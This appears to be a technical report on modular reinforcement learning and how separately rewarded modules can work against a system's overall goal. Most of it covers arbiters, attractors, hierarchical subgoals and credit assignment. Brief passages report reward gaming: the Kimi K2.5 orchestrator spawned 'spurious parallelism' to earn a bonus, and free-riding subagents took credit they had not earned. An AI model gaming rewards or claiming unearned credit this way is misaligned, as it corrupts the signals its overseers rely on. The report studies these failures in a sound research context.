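# Conflicting incentives inside one AI system built from separately rewarded modules

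## What does it mean to reward the parts of one system separately?

Engineers usually build a large AI system from several parts. A self-driving car has one program that finds other vehicles, another that predicts where they will go, and another that picks a path between them. A research assistant based on language models may have one copy of the model that assigns tasks and a dozen more that carry them out. Each of these parts is a module, with its own inputs and outputs, and developers can (and often do) train or score it without changing the rest. They score the vehicle finder on how many vehicles it finds and the path picker on how short or smooth its paths are. But the car's buyer wants to arrive soon and unhurt, which depends on the whole car.

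The global reward measures how well the whole system does its job. A local reward is the measure developers use to train or score a single module. A module can improve on its local reward while the system gets worse on the global reward, and this report examines when that happens. A module has an "incentive", in a non-psychological sense, to do something if doing it raises the score that developers use to train the module or choose between versions of it.

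### Some vocabulary

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number indicating how good the result was. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the total reward over time.

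Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A module's incentives depend on its discount factor, γ, as well as its rewards, so two modules with identical rewards can favour opposite actions. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the faster policy is better. A lower γ reduces the value of later rewards more sharply. If two modules can each take 1 point now or 3 points in five steps, the later reward is worth about 2.85 to a module with γ = 0.99, which does better by waiting, but only about 0.09 to a module with γ = 0.5, which does better by taking the point now.

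The action value, or Q-value, is the return an agent can expect if it takes a particular action in a particular situation and follows its policy from then on. Unlike a ranking of actions, a module's Q-values show how much better one action is than another under that module's reward.

Many modules today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The gradient is a measure of how quickly the score would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. A training step uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly to improve the score.

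Credit assignment means working out which decision, or which part of a system, produced a result. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961. They distinguish between crediting the right moment in a long run of actions, the right weights in a network, and the right agent in a group. A system made of learning modules can face all three problems at once.

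### Four ways to divide a system

One way is to give each module a different goal. The modules all face the same situation, but each has something different to maximise, and an arbiter turns their preferences into one action. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a version in which each subagent supplies Q-values computed under its own reward, and the arbiter picks the action with the largest sum. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes a simulated agent that must keep four internal levels near their set points by gathering four resources. The modular version has four networks that all receive the same view and all four levels, but each network's reward depends on only one level. The paper compares this with a single network whose reward covers all four levels.

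A system can also be divided by level, with a manager that sets subgoals and a worker that earns its reward by reaching them. The worker's reward can be as simple as 1 when the current state matches the subgoal and 0 otherwise, whether or not the subgoal was sensible. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* shows how to break one large decision problem into a hierarchy of smaller ones and write the value of the whole as a sum of the values of the pieces.

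Dividing a system by stage produces a pipeline, in which each module works on the output of the one before it. The classic self-driving car is the standard example, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes its stages. A mapping and localisation layer works out where the car is. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Planning uses that information to generate a trajectory, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. This arrangement is attractive because engineers can debug, improve or replace one stage while leaving the others alone.

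The newest way to divide a system is by role, giving different jobs to several instances of a language model, sometimes copies of the same one. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes the "agent swarm", in which one orchestrator plans the task, creates subagents as it goes, gives them different roles and tools, and combines what they report. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites Moonshot AI's report that its Kimi K2.5 runs up to 100 subagents over 1,500 coordinated steps, and the later K2.6 up to 300 over 4,000. Developers can reward every agent for the final answer, reward each agent for its own subtask, or write a separate marking scheme for each role. Zhang finds that the larger systems mostly blend several kinds of reward, using hand-tuned weights.

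These divisions overlap. An orchestrator is a manager under another name, and one stage of a pipeline may contain modules split by goal.

### Built, trained or rewarded separately

A diagram of a system's modules doesn't show their incentives, because engineers may build modules separately and then train them together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys driving systems whose internal representations and training objectives are all designed around the final driving behaviour. Such a system can still have recognisable perception and prediction modules, but the gradient from the plan passes back through them. To the extent that this gradient trains the perception module, perception improves only in ways that help the car drive.

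Modules can also learn separately from a single reward. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026), each robot runs a separate learning process for the sensors facing each direction. A fusion mechanism merges their chosen actions into one, and every process receives the reward that the merged action earns. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) shows that learners can come to track their own contributions without separate rewards. In a game called Fetch, a team of two earned 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each return, whichever player made it. Each player had its own Q-function, trained only on the team's total, yet the two Q-functions came to divide the points largely according to who had earned them.

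Kimi K2.5 is an intermediate case. Moonshot trains the orchestrator and freezes the subagents, which are earlier versions of the model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives credit assignment as one reason for this, since whether the final answer is correct does not show how well each subagent did its part. The subagents have no incentives during this training because nothing they do changes their weights.

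Separate weights are not enough even for the more modest aim of changing one part and leaving the others alone. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, explain why with a burrito kitchen. One cook heats the tortillas, one adds the meat and one wraps the burritos in foil. The meat makes customers ill, and they leave angry reviews. Only the meat cook needs to change, but a learning rule that spreads the reviews over all three cooks will also disturb the heating and wrapping, which were fine and which the kitchen needs for its quesadillas. Chang and colleagues proved that changing modules independently requires independent feedback as well as independent mechanisms. In a test where only the last of three decisions had to change, an algorithm with independent feedback adapted 13.9 times more efficiently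 than PPO, a widely used method without it. The test was a toy task, and the theorem is about how modules change, not whether their incentives conflict.

Separate rewards guarantee separate incentives, as in the agent with four networks and four levels to regulate. But separate incentives need not be opposed. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives every component a local reward and keeps adjusting it so that a gain on the local reward should also be a gain for the system. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues also point out that well-optimised components can work together badly simply because an upstream module may lack information about which inputs suit the module downstream.

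### The delivery robot

An imaginary delivery robot has two modules, a planner and a controller. The planner chooses between a tight route, which stays close to the walls and cuts corners, and a roomy one. Its developers reward it for shorter routes, so the tight route earns 3 and the roomy one earns 2. The controller drives the robot. Its developers score it on how closely the robot follows the planned route, so driving slowly earns 3 and driving fast earns 2. The robot's owner counts deliveries per hour.

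| Route | Speed | Planner's reward | Controller's reward | Deliveries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | Slow | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Roomy | Slow | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tight | Fast | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Roomy | Fast | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The planner gets more reward for the tight route at either speed, and the controller gets more for driving slowly on either route. Training therefore leads the robot to drive the tight route slowly (the top row), which yields 4 deliveries an hour, the worst result in the table. Both modules have perfect scores there, so an engineer who checked them one at a time would find nothing to fix. Adding the scores would mislead the engineer further, because the local rewards sum to 6 in the worst row and 4 in the best.

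The conflict is entirely between the modules' local rewards and the robot's purpose. The modules are not competing, since neither one's choice affects the other's reward, so letting them bargain would achieve nothing. The situation slightly resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but in that game both players would do better by their own measure if both switched, whereas here both modules would lose a point.

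Suppose the owner scraps both local rewards and trains each module on deliveries per hour. Now the roomy route wins at either speed and fast driving wins on either route, so the modules arrive at 10. What the owner loses is a clear view of who did what. The move from the worst row to the best adds 6 deliveries. If the planner switches first, its switch adds 1 and the controller's adds 5; if the controller switches first, its switch adds 2 and the planner's adds 4. The table alone does not settle how much of the gain belongs to the planner. With two modules this hardly matters. Over 1,500 steps, Zhang argues, one reward at the end leaves a weak and fragile signal for any single decision, which is a large part of why engineers want local rewards at all. (Difference rewards, which score a module by how much worse the system would do without its contribution, are one attempt at a compromise.)

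The numbers in the table are invented. The example shows that sensible-looking local rewards can produce the worst available outcome, but not how often real systems resemble the table.

### Conflict, gaming and emergent goals

Discussions of modular systems often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence. The mildest is that local rewards can conflict with the global reward, as they do in the delivery robot. To show this in a real system, an experimenter has to change one module so that its local score rises, hold the others fixed, run the whole system, and find that the global reward falls. Retraining the other modules afterwards is also useful, because the loss may disappear once they adapt. Poor performance by a modular system is much weaker evidence of conflict, because it can have other causes. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists "misaligned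 task objectives across modules" among the weaknesses of modular driving systems, along with compounding errors and information bottlenecks. Small perception errors can grow as they pass through later modules, even when every module's reward is consistent with the global reward.

Gaming is raising a reward in a way that does not serve the purpose the reward stands for. The robot's planner produced the short routes its developers asked for, so it was not gaming its reward. The Kimi orchestrator is a better example. Moonshot gave it a bonus for creating subagents because it otherwise tended to do everything itself. The bonus made possible what the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* calls "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator spawns many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. Moonshot added a reward for finished subtasks to prevent this, and gradually reduced both extra rewards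 to zero during training. Showing that gaming has occurred requires measuring both the reward and whatever it was supposed to track, and finding that the two diverge.

To show that one module games another, an experimenter also has to show that it gains at the other's expense or from the other's work. Zhang describes free-riding, where a subagent contributes almost nothing but receives an equal share of the credit. This happens under a shared reward, so separate rewards are not the only cause of such problems. An experimenter can test for exploitation by removing the suspect module, or replacing it with a dummy, and seeing whether the result changes. *BOAD* (2025), a method for assembling teams of software-engineering subagents, shows why this test is needed. A subagent can look effective merely because it often appears alongside strong ones, in which case the scoring is at fault and no module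 has learned to exploit another.

The boldest claim is that the whole system can acquire an emergent goal, an outcome it reliably pursues although no module is rewarded for it. The robot's rate of four deliveries an hour results from two other pursuits, so it is not a goal of the robot. Suppose the robot also never crosses the lobby. This is probably because the tight routes run elsewhere, which the owner can test by moving the furniture until the tightest route goes through the lobby. If the robot then crosses it, the avoidance was a by-product. If the robot still finds ways round after several rearrangements, even though this lowers the planner's score, the avoidance needs another explanation. Even then, the owner would have to rule out that one module brought the habit from earlier training. That is hard with language models, which have many habits before anyone assigns them a role.

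## What happens when modules with different goals must agree on one action?

The delivery robot's planner chose the route and its controller chose the speed, so each made its own decision. But modules with different goals often have to share a decision. A robot that must deliver parcels and keep its battery charged can drive toward only one destination at a time. Even if every module has learned its own task correctly, the robot can behave absurdly because of how the arbiter combines the modules' values.

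Researchers call this arrangement modular reinforcement learning, and they use it largely because it makes learning problems smaller. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated bunny that must find food and avoid a wolf on a 5 × 5 grid. The bunny, the food and the wolf can each be in any of 25 cells, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 possible situations. A food module can ignore the wolf and a wolf module can ignore the food, so each faces only 25² = 625. Both modules observe every move the bunny makes, and each learns from its own reward.

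The usual arbiter is the one from Q-decomposition, which picks the action with the largest total Q-value:

Q_total(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Adding up the modules' values for each action can select a compromise that a vote would miss. Suppose action A is worth 10 to one module and 0 to the other, action B is worth 0 and 10, and action C is worth 7 to both. Neither module ranks C first, so an arbiter that receives only each module's favourite will never choose it. Under summation, C wins with 14, against 10 each for A and B. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of arbiters that give control to one module at a time.

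### Whose future does a Q-value describe?

A Q-value includes future reward, and future reward depends on what the agent does next. A module in a shared body does not control that. Two standard learning rules treat the problem differently. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, a module receives reward r, and the agent lands in state s′. The module then moves its value for (s, a) towards a target:

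Q-learning: r + γ × (the module's highest Q-value in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the module's Q-value for the action the agent actually takes in s′)

Q-learning therefore calculates values as if the module will choose every action from the next step onwards, which Gupta and colleagues call an "illusion of control". Sarsa instead bases its values on the actions the arbiter will actually choose.

Russell and Zimdars showed in 2003 that the choice between Sarsa and Q-learning decides whether Q-decomposition works. If every subagent uses Sarsa, the agent arrives at a policy that maximizes the sum of the local rewards, but if they use Q-learning it generally does not. This is because Sarsa's values all describe the same policy, so adding them gives the true value of that policy, whereas Q-learning's values can describe different policies, and their sum may not be the value of any one of them. Maximizing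 the sum of local rewards would not help the delivery robot, whose local rewards had their highest sum in the row with the fewest deliveries.

The difference depends not only on whether an algorithm is "on-policy", meaning that it learns about the policy the agent is following, as Sarsa does. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) studies agents whose chosen actions may be overridden, as a module's can be under an arbiter. One generalisation of Sarsa, although on-policy, ends up behaving like Q-learning in these conditions. An engineer who wants the 2003 guarantee therefore has to check which future a particular algorithm's values describe, as well as whether it is on-policy.

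### How an agent can wait forever

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when an arbiter adds values that describe different futures. Their smallest example has two Q-learning modules and three actions. The agent can take a prize worth r₁ to module 1, take a prize worth r₂ to module 2, or wait one step. Taking either prize ends the episode, so the agent forfeits the other.

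Taking the first prize scores r₁ + 0, and taking the second scores 0 + r₂. For waiting, module 1's value is γr₁, because its Q-value describes a future in which the agent takes the first prize on the next step. Module 2's value is γr₂, for a future in which the agent takes the second. The arbiter adds the two:

score for waiting = γ(r₁ + r₂)

If that exceeds both r₁ and r₂, the agent waits. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it waits again and never takes either prize.

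With both prizes worth 1 and γ = 0.9, waiting scores 1.8 and taking a prize scores 1.0. The real value of waiting one step is at most 0.9, since the agent can collect only one prize. The agent stops waiting if one prize is worth enough more than the other. If they are worth 10 and 1, waiting scores 9.9, so the agent takes the 10. If the larger prize is worth only 8, the agent waits again, because waiting scores 8.1 and taking the prize scores 8.

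Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an attractor. They compare it with Buridan's ass, the donkey of the philosophers that dies because it cannot choose between food and water, but the donkey's problem is a tie and a coin toss would solve it. In an attractor, waiting has strictly the highest score, so random tie-breaking does nothing. The underlying error is a swap in the order of two operations. The arbiter should find the action with the best total, but Q-learning has already taken each module's best action separately, and

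sum of the modules' best values ≥ best value of the sum

with equality only when some action is best for every module. The agent therefore overestimates exactly those states in which its modules disagree.

Attractors can arise even when the agent could collect every prize. Suppose a wall lies to the south and there are three fruits, each two moves away, placed so that a step towards any one of them is a step away from the other two. Bumping into the wall scores 3γ², and stepping towards a fruit scores γ + 2γ³. At γ = 0.9 that is 2.43 against 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely, although it could have eaten all three fruits. The same happens at any γ between 0.5 and 1. A trapped agent may also wander among a set of such states without ever completing a goal.

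Laroche and colleagues proved that attractors cannot arise under either of two conditions. The first is that no module has an action worse than losing a turn. This can hold in scheduling, where each module tracks progress on one job, but it fails in navigation, where a step away from a goal is worse than standing still. The second is that the task is deterministic, no reward is negative, the agent can reverse every action, and γ is no higher than 1/(number of actions − 1). For an agent with four moves, that limit is one third, which makes the agent very short-sighted, since a reward ten steps away counts for only about 0.00002 of its full value.

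### Egocentric, agnostic and empathic planning

The paper gives the name egocentric to modules whose values describe their own best future, as Q-learning's do. It compares them with two alternatives. An agnostic module's values describe a future of random actions, and an empathic module's values describe the arbiter's actual choices. With two prizes of 1 and γ = 0.9, only the egocentric version waits:

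| Planning method | Later actions that the values describe | Score for waiting | Score for taking a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | The module's own best actions | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Agnostic | All actions equally likely | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Empathic | The arbiter's choices | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Agnostic planning has no attractors, because averaging over actions and summing over modules give the same result in either order. But it makes the agent too cautious. The agent values a narrow bridge as if it were going to take random steps on it, so it never crosses. Empathic planning has the strongest theoretical support, since Laroche and colleagues proved that the agent converges to the globally optimal policy if every module has access to the full state. But engineers use modules largely so that each one needs only a small part of the state. A module with a partial view has to estimate what the arbiter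 will do, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Laroche and colleagues tested egocentric, agnostic and empathic planning on Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, 75 of which each have a 50% chance of holding a fruit at the start of a game. Eating a fruit earns 1 point, touching one of the two randomly moving ghosts loses 10, and a game lasts at most 300 steps. The agent had one module for every possible fruit position. With egocentric planning and γ = 0.9, the agent moved to the middle of the maze and stayed there, moving only to dodge ghosts. It scored barely better than a simple linear learner. With γ = 0.4, egocentric planning was near-optimal, because heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze. At γ = 0.9, the agnostic agent rarely ate all the fruit, while the empathic agent was near-optimal. The empathic agent had trouble collecting the last few fruits,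 though, and took about 20 turns longer to finish than the egocentric agent at γ = 0.4.

Short-sightedness hurt performance when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, because at γ = 0.4 the value of a distant fruit is so small that the noise obscures it. The empathic agent did better than the egocentric one even with noise that had 100 times the variance.

These results favour modules that take account of the arbiter, but such modules are harder to reuse. An engineer can move an egocentric module to a different agent unchanged because its values do not depend on the other modules. An empathic module's values depend on the arbiter's choices and so on every other module. Adding or removing a module therefore makes the others' values out of date until they relearn them. The same caution applies to *Strategy Masking* (2025), which keeps separate values for different behaviours and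 lets a user hide some of them when the agent makes decisions. Hiding a component changes the agent's incentives at once, but any remaining values that the agent learned under the old joint policy still describe that policy.

### Modules that count in different units

Adding Q-values also assumes that a point means the same thing to every module. A team that writes all the modules together can ensure this, but a module borrowed from another project may use a different scale. Multiplying all of a module's rewards by 10 doesn't change what it would do alone, because the value of every option grows tenfold, but it gives the module ten times as much weight in the sum. Suppose the bunny's food module favours a step north by 1 point and its wolf module favours a step south by 0.4. The bunny goes north. If the wolf module's rewards are multiplied by 10, its preference for south grows to 4 points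 and the bunny goes south, although the wolf is no closer.

Simpkins and Isbell gave their food module a reward of 1 for eating and -0.1 for every step without food. Their wolf module received -1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step without meeting it. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, the agent that summed Q-values settled at a clearly lower score.

Their fix, Arbi-Q, makes the arbiter a learner with its own reward. At each step the arbiter picks a module, and the bunny makes that module's preferred move. The arbiter earns 1 when the bunny eats, 0 when it meets the wolf, and 0.5 on any other step. It never adds or compares the modules' Q-values, so their scales cannot matter. It learns to pick the wolf module when the wolf is near and the food module otherwise. Arbi-Q scored about as well as the summing agent did with well-matched rewards, and its score held when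 the wolf module's rewards were ten times larger. The comparison slightly favors Arbi-Q, because its arbiter trains on the same score used to judge both agents, and the summing agent never received that score. The finding about scales still holds, because the summing agent did worse with mismatched rewards than it had with well-matched ones.

Arbi-Q has drawbacks. Someone has to write the global reward. If the arbiter must see the whole state to maximize that reward, much of the saving in size disappears. In the bunny world, the arbiter's table of values has 31,250 entries, against 62,500 for a single learner. And because Arbi-Q always takes one module's highest-ranked action, it cannot choose a compromise such as action C.

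Gupta and colleagues reintroduced compromise in a method called GRACIAS. Their arbiter gives each module a weight between 0 and 1 in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights to raise the global reward. They report that GRACIAS was highly robust to mismatched scales, while the earlier methods lost much of their performance. On the Atari game Qbert, it needed less experience to reach scores similar to those of Double-DQN, a standard single-network learner of the time. Its modules still use Q-learning and so overestimate, but the arbiter can correct for that. In the example with two equal prizes, weights of 1 and 0.1 lower the score for waiting to 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, just below the 1.0 for taking the first prize. Waiting earns no global reward, so training pushes the arbiter towards weights like these.

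### Why no arbiter can be fair to every set of modules

Arbi-Q and GRACIAS both need a global reward. A formula that could combine any modules sensibly without one would be more convenient, but Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that it cannot exist if "sensibly" means what one would naturally expect. They treated the agent as a small society in which the modules vote on actions, and applied the reasoning of Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections. As Simpkins and Isbell set out the result, no arbiter can meet all of these conditions when there are three or more actions:

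- Universality: the arbiter can handle any possible set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers action A, the arbiter selects A.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether some other action C is available makes no difference to how A and B compare.
- Scale invariance: rescaling one module's Q-values does not change the arbiter's choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module gets its way all the time.

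Most of the difficulty comes from scale invariance, which prevents the arbiter from comparing the strength of different modules' preferences. That leaves it with little more than rankings, which can form a cycle when combined. Suppose three modules rank three actions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so majority voting has no winner. Summing Q-values never produces such a cycle and, taking the modules' values as given, meets every condition on the list except scale invariance.

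Engineers therefore have to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. A team that puts all its rewards on a common scale gives up scale invariance and can add the modules' values together. A team that knows in advance which modules its agent will contain can give up universality, and may find that those modules never produce a circle. Bhat and colleagues argued for giving up non-dictatorship by giving a "benevolent dictator" authority over the modules, and Arbi-Q's arbiter is one. They also proposed treating arbitration as scheduling, with the trade-offs between subproblems written explicitly into the program. Unless the modules happen to be compatible, a person ends up deciding how much of one goal is worth how much of another, because the modules' values don't contain that information.

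Voters in an election may misstate their preferences, and the independence condition is partly a safeguard against modules doing the equivalent. Such misreporting is hardly a concern for modules that use Q-learning or Sarsa, because the learning rule determines the values they report. It matters more when modules learn what to report, as in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026), where they learn to bid for the right to act.

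### Agents with competing needs

The best experimental evidence for separate modules comes from simulated agents with several needs to satisfy at once. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Zack Dulberg and colleagues at Princeton put an agent with four needs on a grid, with each resource concentrated in a different place. The agent could see only the 3 × 3 patch around it. Its internal level of each resource started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 a step, so an agent that settled beside one resource would run short of the other three. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps. The modular design and the single network had the same number of adjustable weights, about 1.09 million.

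Learning agents usually need a period of random actions to discover what their world contains. Dulberg and colleagues varied how long the agents took to phase out random actions, from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better with longer periods, while the modular agent did about equally well with any period and, with 1 step, matched or beat the best single networks. The researchers attribute this to conflict between the modules, which leads the agent to explore. When the agent pursues one resource, the modules for the other three learn about places their own values would not have led it to.

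In another test, the researchers fixed one level at 20 halfway through the agent's life, far above any level the agent had encountered before. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

Part of that difference may come from how the single network's reward was calculated. The reward was the fall in a total "drive", the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four levels' deviations from target. If three levels are on target and the fourth is off by 1, correcting it lowers the drive from 1 to 0 and earns a reward of 1. But if another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 above its target, it adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum. The same correction then lowers the drive from about 225.002 to 225, for a reward of 0.002. The single network lost nearly all of its signal about the other needs, while the rewards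 of the three modules responsible for them did not change. A single network trained on the plain sum of the four modules' rewards would have made a fairer comparison.

The discount factor also limits what the experiment can show. Dulberg and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for both designs because it suited the single network best. In the example with two equal prizes, the attractor disappears at exactly 0.5, where waiting scores 1.0, the same as taking a prize. Their modules used Q-learning and their arbiter added the values, a combination that gets stuck at higher discount factors, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that depend on more distant rewards.

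*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023) followed with a larger set of simulations. Modular agents again explored without outside prompting and coped better when their environment changed. They also kept regulating their levels well as the number of needs grew. The paper's analysis attributes this robustness to exploration and more efficient internal representations. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) extends the idea of separate policies for conflicting objectives to language models. It introduces a coefficient for how strongly objectives conflict and handles the conflict with a routed ensemble of policies. It reports significant gains in sample efficiency and robustness on language modelling, robotic control and training from human feedback.

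### Robots that tolerated a change of reward

Another advantage may be tolerance of a badly chosen reward. The evidence comes from *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (May 2026), in which groups of 4 to 36 simulated robots learned to avoid collisions while collecting pucks. Each robot had eight sensors, each with its own learner that distinguished only whether or not a neighbour was close by in that direction. The eight learners therefore handled 16 situations in total, while a single learner considering all eight readings together would have to handle 2⁸ = 256. This reduction is useful because some robots of this kind have only 2 KB of memory.

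The researchers trained the robots on a difference reward, then switched to a selfish reward, which was the time a robot spent productively minus the time it spent dealing with collisions. A learner that used all 256 situations did much worse with the selfish reward. The modular robots did about as well as before, and the researchers say they cannot yet explain why.

One possible reason is that less of a modular robot's behaviour depends on the reward. A learner whose sensor is clear always recommends its own direction, whatever the reward, and only learners that detect a neighbour choose from experience. All eight learners in a robot share one reward, so the study tests modules with different views of the world but not different goals. A hand-written collision-avoidance method called dynamic window roughly matched the modular robots in two of the three arenas and beat them in the third.

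### Aims that a single reward cannot express

There is also a theoretical argument for keeping rewards separate. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked when an agent's several objectives could be replaced by one ordinary reward function, which gives a single number that depends only on the current state and action. They proved that this works only if the overall aim amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

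Many reasonable aims can't be expressed as a weighted sum of the objectives. An engineer might want the worst-served objective to do as well as possible. Suppose three policies earn (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. By the engineer's standard the balanced policy is best, but no weighted sum with positive weights w₁ and w₂ ranks it first. The balanced policy gets 4(w₁ + w₂), while the policy that earns 10 on the more heavily weighted objective gets at least 5(w₁ + w₂). Other examples are strict priorities, where the second objective matters only between policies that tie on the first, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

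The theorem counts a single reward as replacing the original aim only if it ranks every policy, including the bad ones, as that aim does. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward would always exist, at least when that policy is deterministic and does not depend on the past. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard because training seldom finds the best policy in complex environments, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect policies that training does find.

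Splitting an agent into modules does not by itself avoid the theorem's limits. If the modules' values all describe the same policy, a sum of those values with fixed weights equals the value of that policy under a weighted sum of the rewards, so the agent could have used that single reward instead. Arbi-Q's choice of module and GRACIAS's weights can vary from state to state, but both methods train the arbiter on a single global reward, which has the same limits. An arbiter has to combine its modules in some other way to pursue an aim that a single reward cannot express.

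Strict priorities are one such way, and al Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Intrinsic motivation with multi objective reinforcement learning*, applied a version of them to curiosity. Designers often add a bonus for exploring to an agent's other rewards. In al Husaini and Rolf's experiments, an agent rewarded this way explored too much and took unnecessary risks. When they made curiosity one objective in an order of priority, the agent still explored robustly and kept up the objectives it needed to sustain itself.

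## What goes wrong when one module sets goals for another?

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a manager module gives a worker module a subgoal, leaves it in control for several steps, and then sets another. An arbiter, by contrast, combines modules that all rate the same actions. Usually only the manager earns the global reward. A bad result may come from a poor subgoal or poor execution, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats telling these apart as a separate credit-assignment problem.

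### Who earns what

The strictest rule for rewarding modules comes from *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993), which arranges an agent's modules in a hierarchy. Each manager sets tasks for the workers one level below, which may be managers themselves, and only the lowest level moves the agent. Under the rule, called reward hiding, a worker is rewarded for completing the task its manager set, even if the task was a mistake, and gets nothing for failing at it, even if it happens to bring about what the manager needed. Workers can therefore become skilled long before their manager has learned which tasks to set. A second principle, information hiding, keeps each level's problem small by limiting the information available to it. For example, a worker has no access to the task its manager is trying to complete.

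Dayan and Hinton tried this in a maze of 32 × 32 squares, which they repeatedly divided into quarters, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search of the current one. It updated its values only when the levels below had carried out its orders, so it did not learn from outcomes its orders had not caused. At first the feudal agent was slower than ordinary Q-learning, because it wasted many moves trying to carry out impossible orders. Later it learned the way to the goal much faster, and the same happened after the researchers moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune the learning settings, so the size of the advantage is not very informative. An inherent drawback of the design is that each worker must learn every task its manager could set, including the useless ones.

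In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proposed a more flexible unit called an option. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door might start only when a door is present, reach for the knob and turn it, and stop once the door is open. The manager chooses among options much as it would among single actions. An option needs no reward of its own if a programmer writes its policy. To train one, Sutton and colleagues add the ordinary reward it collects along the way to a value for the state in which it stops. In a grid of connected rooms, they gave each option a target hallway and set the value to 1 for stopping there and 0 for stopping anywhere else outside the room.

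In MAXQ, the method from the first section for breaking up a large problem, a programmer writes a hierarchy of subtasks. Each subtask has a stopping condition, a list of actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward, which is a bonus or penalty that depends on where it stops. The subtask learns to maximise the ordinary reward plus the pseudo-reward. Dietterich illustrates this with a taxi that must fetch and then deliver a passenger. Both jobs use the same navigation subtask, so the taxi has to learn to navigate only once.

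### Two doors

A worker can complete its subtask perfectly and still spoil the overall result. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal elsewhere in the building. The robot loses 1 point for every step, and the subtask "leave the room" ends when it reaches either of two doors.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from door to goal | Total steps | Worker's reward | Worker's reward with priced exits |
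|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 12 | 15 | −3 | −15 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 | −5 | −9 |

The worker takes the near door, so the robot needs 15 steps instead of 9. The manager cannot prevent this because the only order it can give is "leave the room", which does not specify a door.

Dietterich, who used a similar maze, calls the 15-step policy recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask has the best policy for that subtask alone, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy gets the best overall result that the hierarchy allows, which here is 9 steps. That may not be the best possible result. If a third door would cut the total to 7 steps but the programmer had left it out of the subtask, 9 steps would still be hierarchically optimal.

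Dietterich deliberately designed MAXQ to aim only for recursive optimality, because a subtask that ignores what comes next can be learned once and reused anywhere. By contrast, a worker that has learned to use the far door because it suits one goal will go the wrong way when the goal is somewhere else.

The programmer can fix this by including the rest of the journey in the worker's reward. With pseudo-rewards of −12 at the near door and −4 at the far one, the worker's totals match the true costs and it takes the far door. The programmer has to know those costs, at least roughly. A bonus of only 1 point for the far door would not change the worker's choice, because its total would be −4 there and −3 at the near door. A program can instead start with guesses and revise them, but it then has to solve the whole hierarchy repeatedly, which may take as long as solving the original problem without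 a hierarchy. It is often simpler to write a separate subtask for each door and let the manager learn which to use. The programmer can also make the destination one of the subtask's inputs, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes.

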